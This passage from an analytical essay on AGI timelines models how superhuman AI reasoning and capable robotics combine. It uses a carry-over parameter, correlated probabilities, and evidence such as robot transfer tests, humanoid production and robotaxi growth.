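| Physical work counts, and nothing carries over | max(G, R) | 2040 |
| Superintelligence requires capable robots first | max(G, R) | 2040 |

The minimum is used because robotics is ready as soon as the quicker of two routes succeeds, either its own trend or help from superhuman AI. Since the definition requires both reasoning and robots to be ready, the maximum then gives the later of those two dates.

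Two of the assumptions give 2040, but they differ on when an AI that outthinks everyone first exists. If physical work is only part of the definition, that AI exists from 2028, and people live with it for 12 years before it meets the definition. If robots are a prerequisite, it doesn't exist until 2040. It then can't help to finish robotics, so the formula no longer needs h. The evidence for such a prerequisite is weak, but someone who believes in it should expect more time to prepare than someone who only prefers a broader definition.

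The result is most sensitive to h, the number with the least evidence behind it. With 12 years of robotics left in 2028, each value of h corresponds to a speed-up:

| h | Speed of robotics after 2028 | Date if general intelligence carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 times the old trend | 2029 |
| 4 years | 3 times | 2032 |
| 8 years | 1.5 times | 2036 |
| 12 years or more | No faster | 2040 |

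Each year added to h delays the date by a year, until h reaches 12. Beyond that, a larger h has no effect, because robotics succeeds first without help from general intelligence. If h is 4, changing R from 2040 to 2060 doesn't move the date. A forecaster who expects strong carry-over can therefore be very pessimistic about current robotics and still give an early date.

If Binder is right that AGI could learn to operate existing machines through practice, h might be a year or less. It would be longer if robots need hands that nobody has yet made durable, because some of the remaining work, such as wear tests and factory construction, would take time that AI can't shorten. Suppose that this work makes up three of the 12 years. Then h would be at least 3, however intelligent the AI was. For h to be 4, the other nine years of work would have to go nine times as fast (3 + 9/9).

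All these dates are for the first robots that are good enough. If the definition required robots to be in wide use, the dates would be later by the years it takes to build and install them.

### Why separate probabilities mislead

Forecasters can multiply the probability of superhuman reasoning by the probability of capable robots to get the chance of both only if neither affects the other. Suppose a forecaster thinks superhuman reasoning has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. The same forecaster gives capable robots a 10% chance of arriving by 2034 on their own trend, but a 50% chance if superhuman reasoning arrives by 2030 and speeds up robotics research.

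Multiplying the separate estimates: 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% chance of both

Allowing for the speed-up: 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of both

The second probability has to be the chance of robots given that the reasoning has arrived. Multiplying by the overall chance of robots, 30% (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), still gives only 15%. Multiplying the separate estimates also overstates the chance that AI will be superhuman in 2034 but robots will still be clumsy, giving 45% (0.5 × 0.9) instead of 25%.

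The December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project contains a similar link within software. In its simulations, the earlier AI became superhuman at coding, the faster progress tended to be afterwards, partly because the group built that connection into the model. AI accelerated its own progress at least as sharply as in the group's earlier model in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those in which AI became superhuman at coding in 2027.

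Kokotajlo wasn't sure the connection was right. If AI takes longer to automate research, companies will have more chips when it does, and progress could then be extremely fast. Robotics might work the same way. An AI that became superhuman in 2036 would have many more robots, recordings and factories to use than one that did so in 2028, so h might be smaller, which would partly make up for the later start.

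The median arrival dates for reasoning and robots don't determine the median date for having both, which also depends on whether the two tend to arrive together. If each had a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, independently of the other, the chance of having both by then would be 25%, and the median date for having both would be later than 2035. If they always arrived at the same time, that median would be 2035.

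### What should move a forecast

*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* calls the speed at which robotics takes off "a key crux in timeline disagreements", so evidence about that speed should change people's forecast dates. Which dates should change depends on what is observed.

| Observation | Earlier dates if | Later dates if |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer without new data | Robots do chores that nobody chose until after their training, in homes they have never seen | Each new chore still needs its own recordings |
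| Frontier models running unfamiliar robots | Models without robot training handle tasks that depend on touch and force | The gains disappear when developers leave out robot data |
| Robot production | Factories and warehouses buy most of the humanoids | Most still go to entertainment and research |
| Robotaxi expansion | Driverless cars more than double their share of trips each year | Growth slows as they reach harder cities |

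Transfer without new data is the best evidence about R. Results from 2026 are mixed. Skild's S1 can do much of a new task after watching one video, but π0.7 needed coaching to use an air fryer. *The One Nine Thesis* (Rintamaki, 2026) made the unusually clear forecast that robots could handle objects at human speed with 90% general reliability by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds in 41% of XDOF's tasks, and laundry robots are still slow. Rintamaki said only that this "could" happen, and progress has been rapid since September, so missing the date should push R back only slightly.

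How well frontier models run unfamiliar robots is evidence about h. Companies have used language models to choose a robot's next step for some time, so that alone is not enough. Epoch AI notes that Figure connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this purpose, and that Elon Musk has described Grok as the future coordinator of Tesla's humanoids. A new model that could make an unfamiliar robot fit parts together or tie a bag without having trained on robot data would be much more informative. Until developers disclose what they train on, forecasters should treat such successes as better evidence for an earlier R than for a smaller h.

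Robot production mostly affects dates for widespread use. In the first half of 2026, about 4,000 humanoids went to manufacturers and warehouses. If that number doubled every six months and the robots stayed in service, forecasters should bring forward their dates for large physical effects. The growth would be little evidence about when a robot will first manage a difficult task, except that working robots also produce training data. Low production is a weaker reason to push dates back, because Denain and Rivière expect output to rise quickly once robots are capable enough to be worth buying.

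The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median forecast was that driverless cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). That is a 74-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every 11.6 months. Waymo's fleet has been doubling about every 11 months, so growth is roughly on course, though fleet size is only a rough guide to the share of trips. If the share kept to that pace until the end of 2026 and then doubled only every two years, it would reach only about 5% by the end of 2030, and forecasters should then expect other robots to spread more slowly too.

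How much more slowly depends on whether progress in one kind of robot helps the others. Driverless cars, drones, factory arms and humanoids share some software and suppliers, but learning to handle freeway closures doesn't teach a car company how to make a robot load a dishwasher. Robotaxis are therefore better evidence about permits, safety testing and fleet building than about manipulation. A sudden improvement in manipulation should bring R forward even if Waymo stopped expanding.
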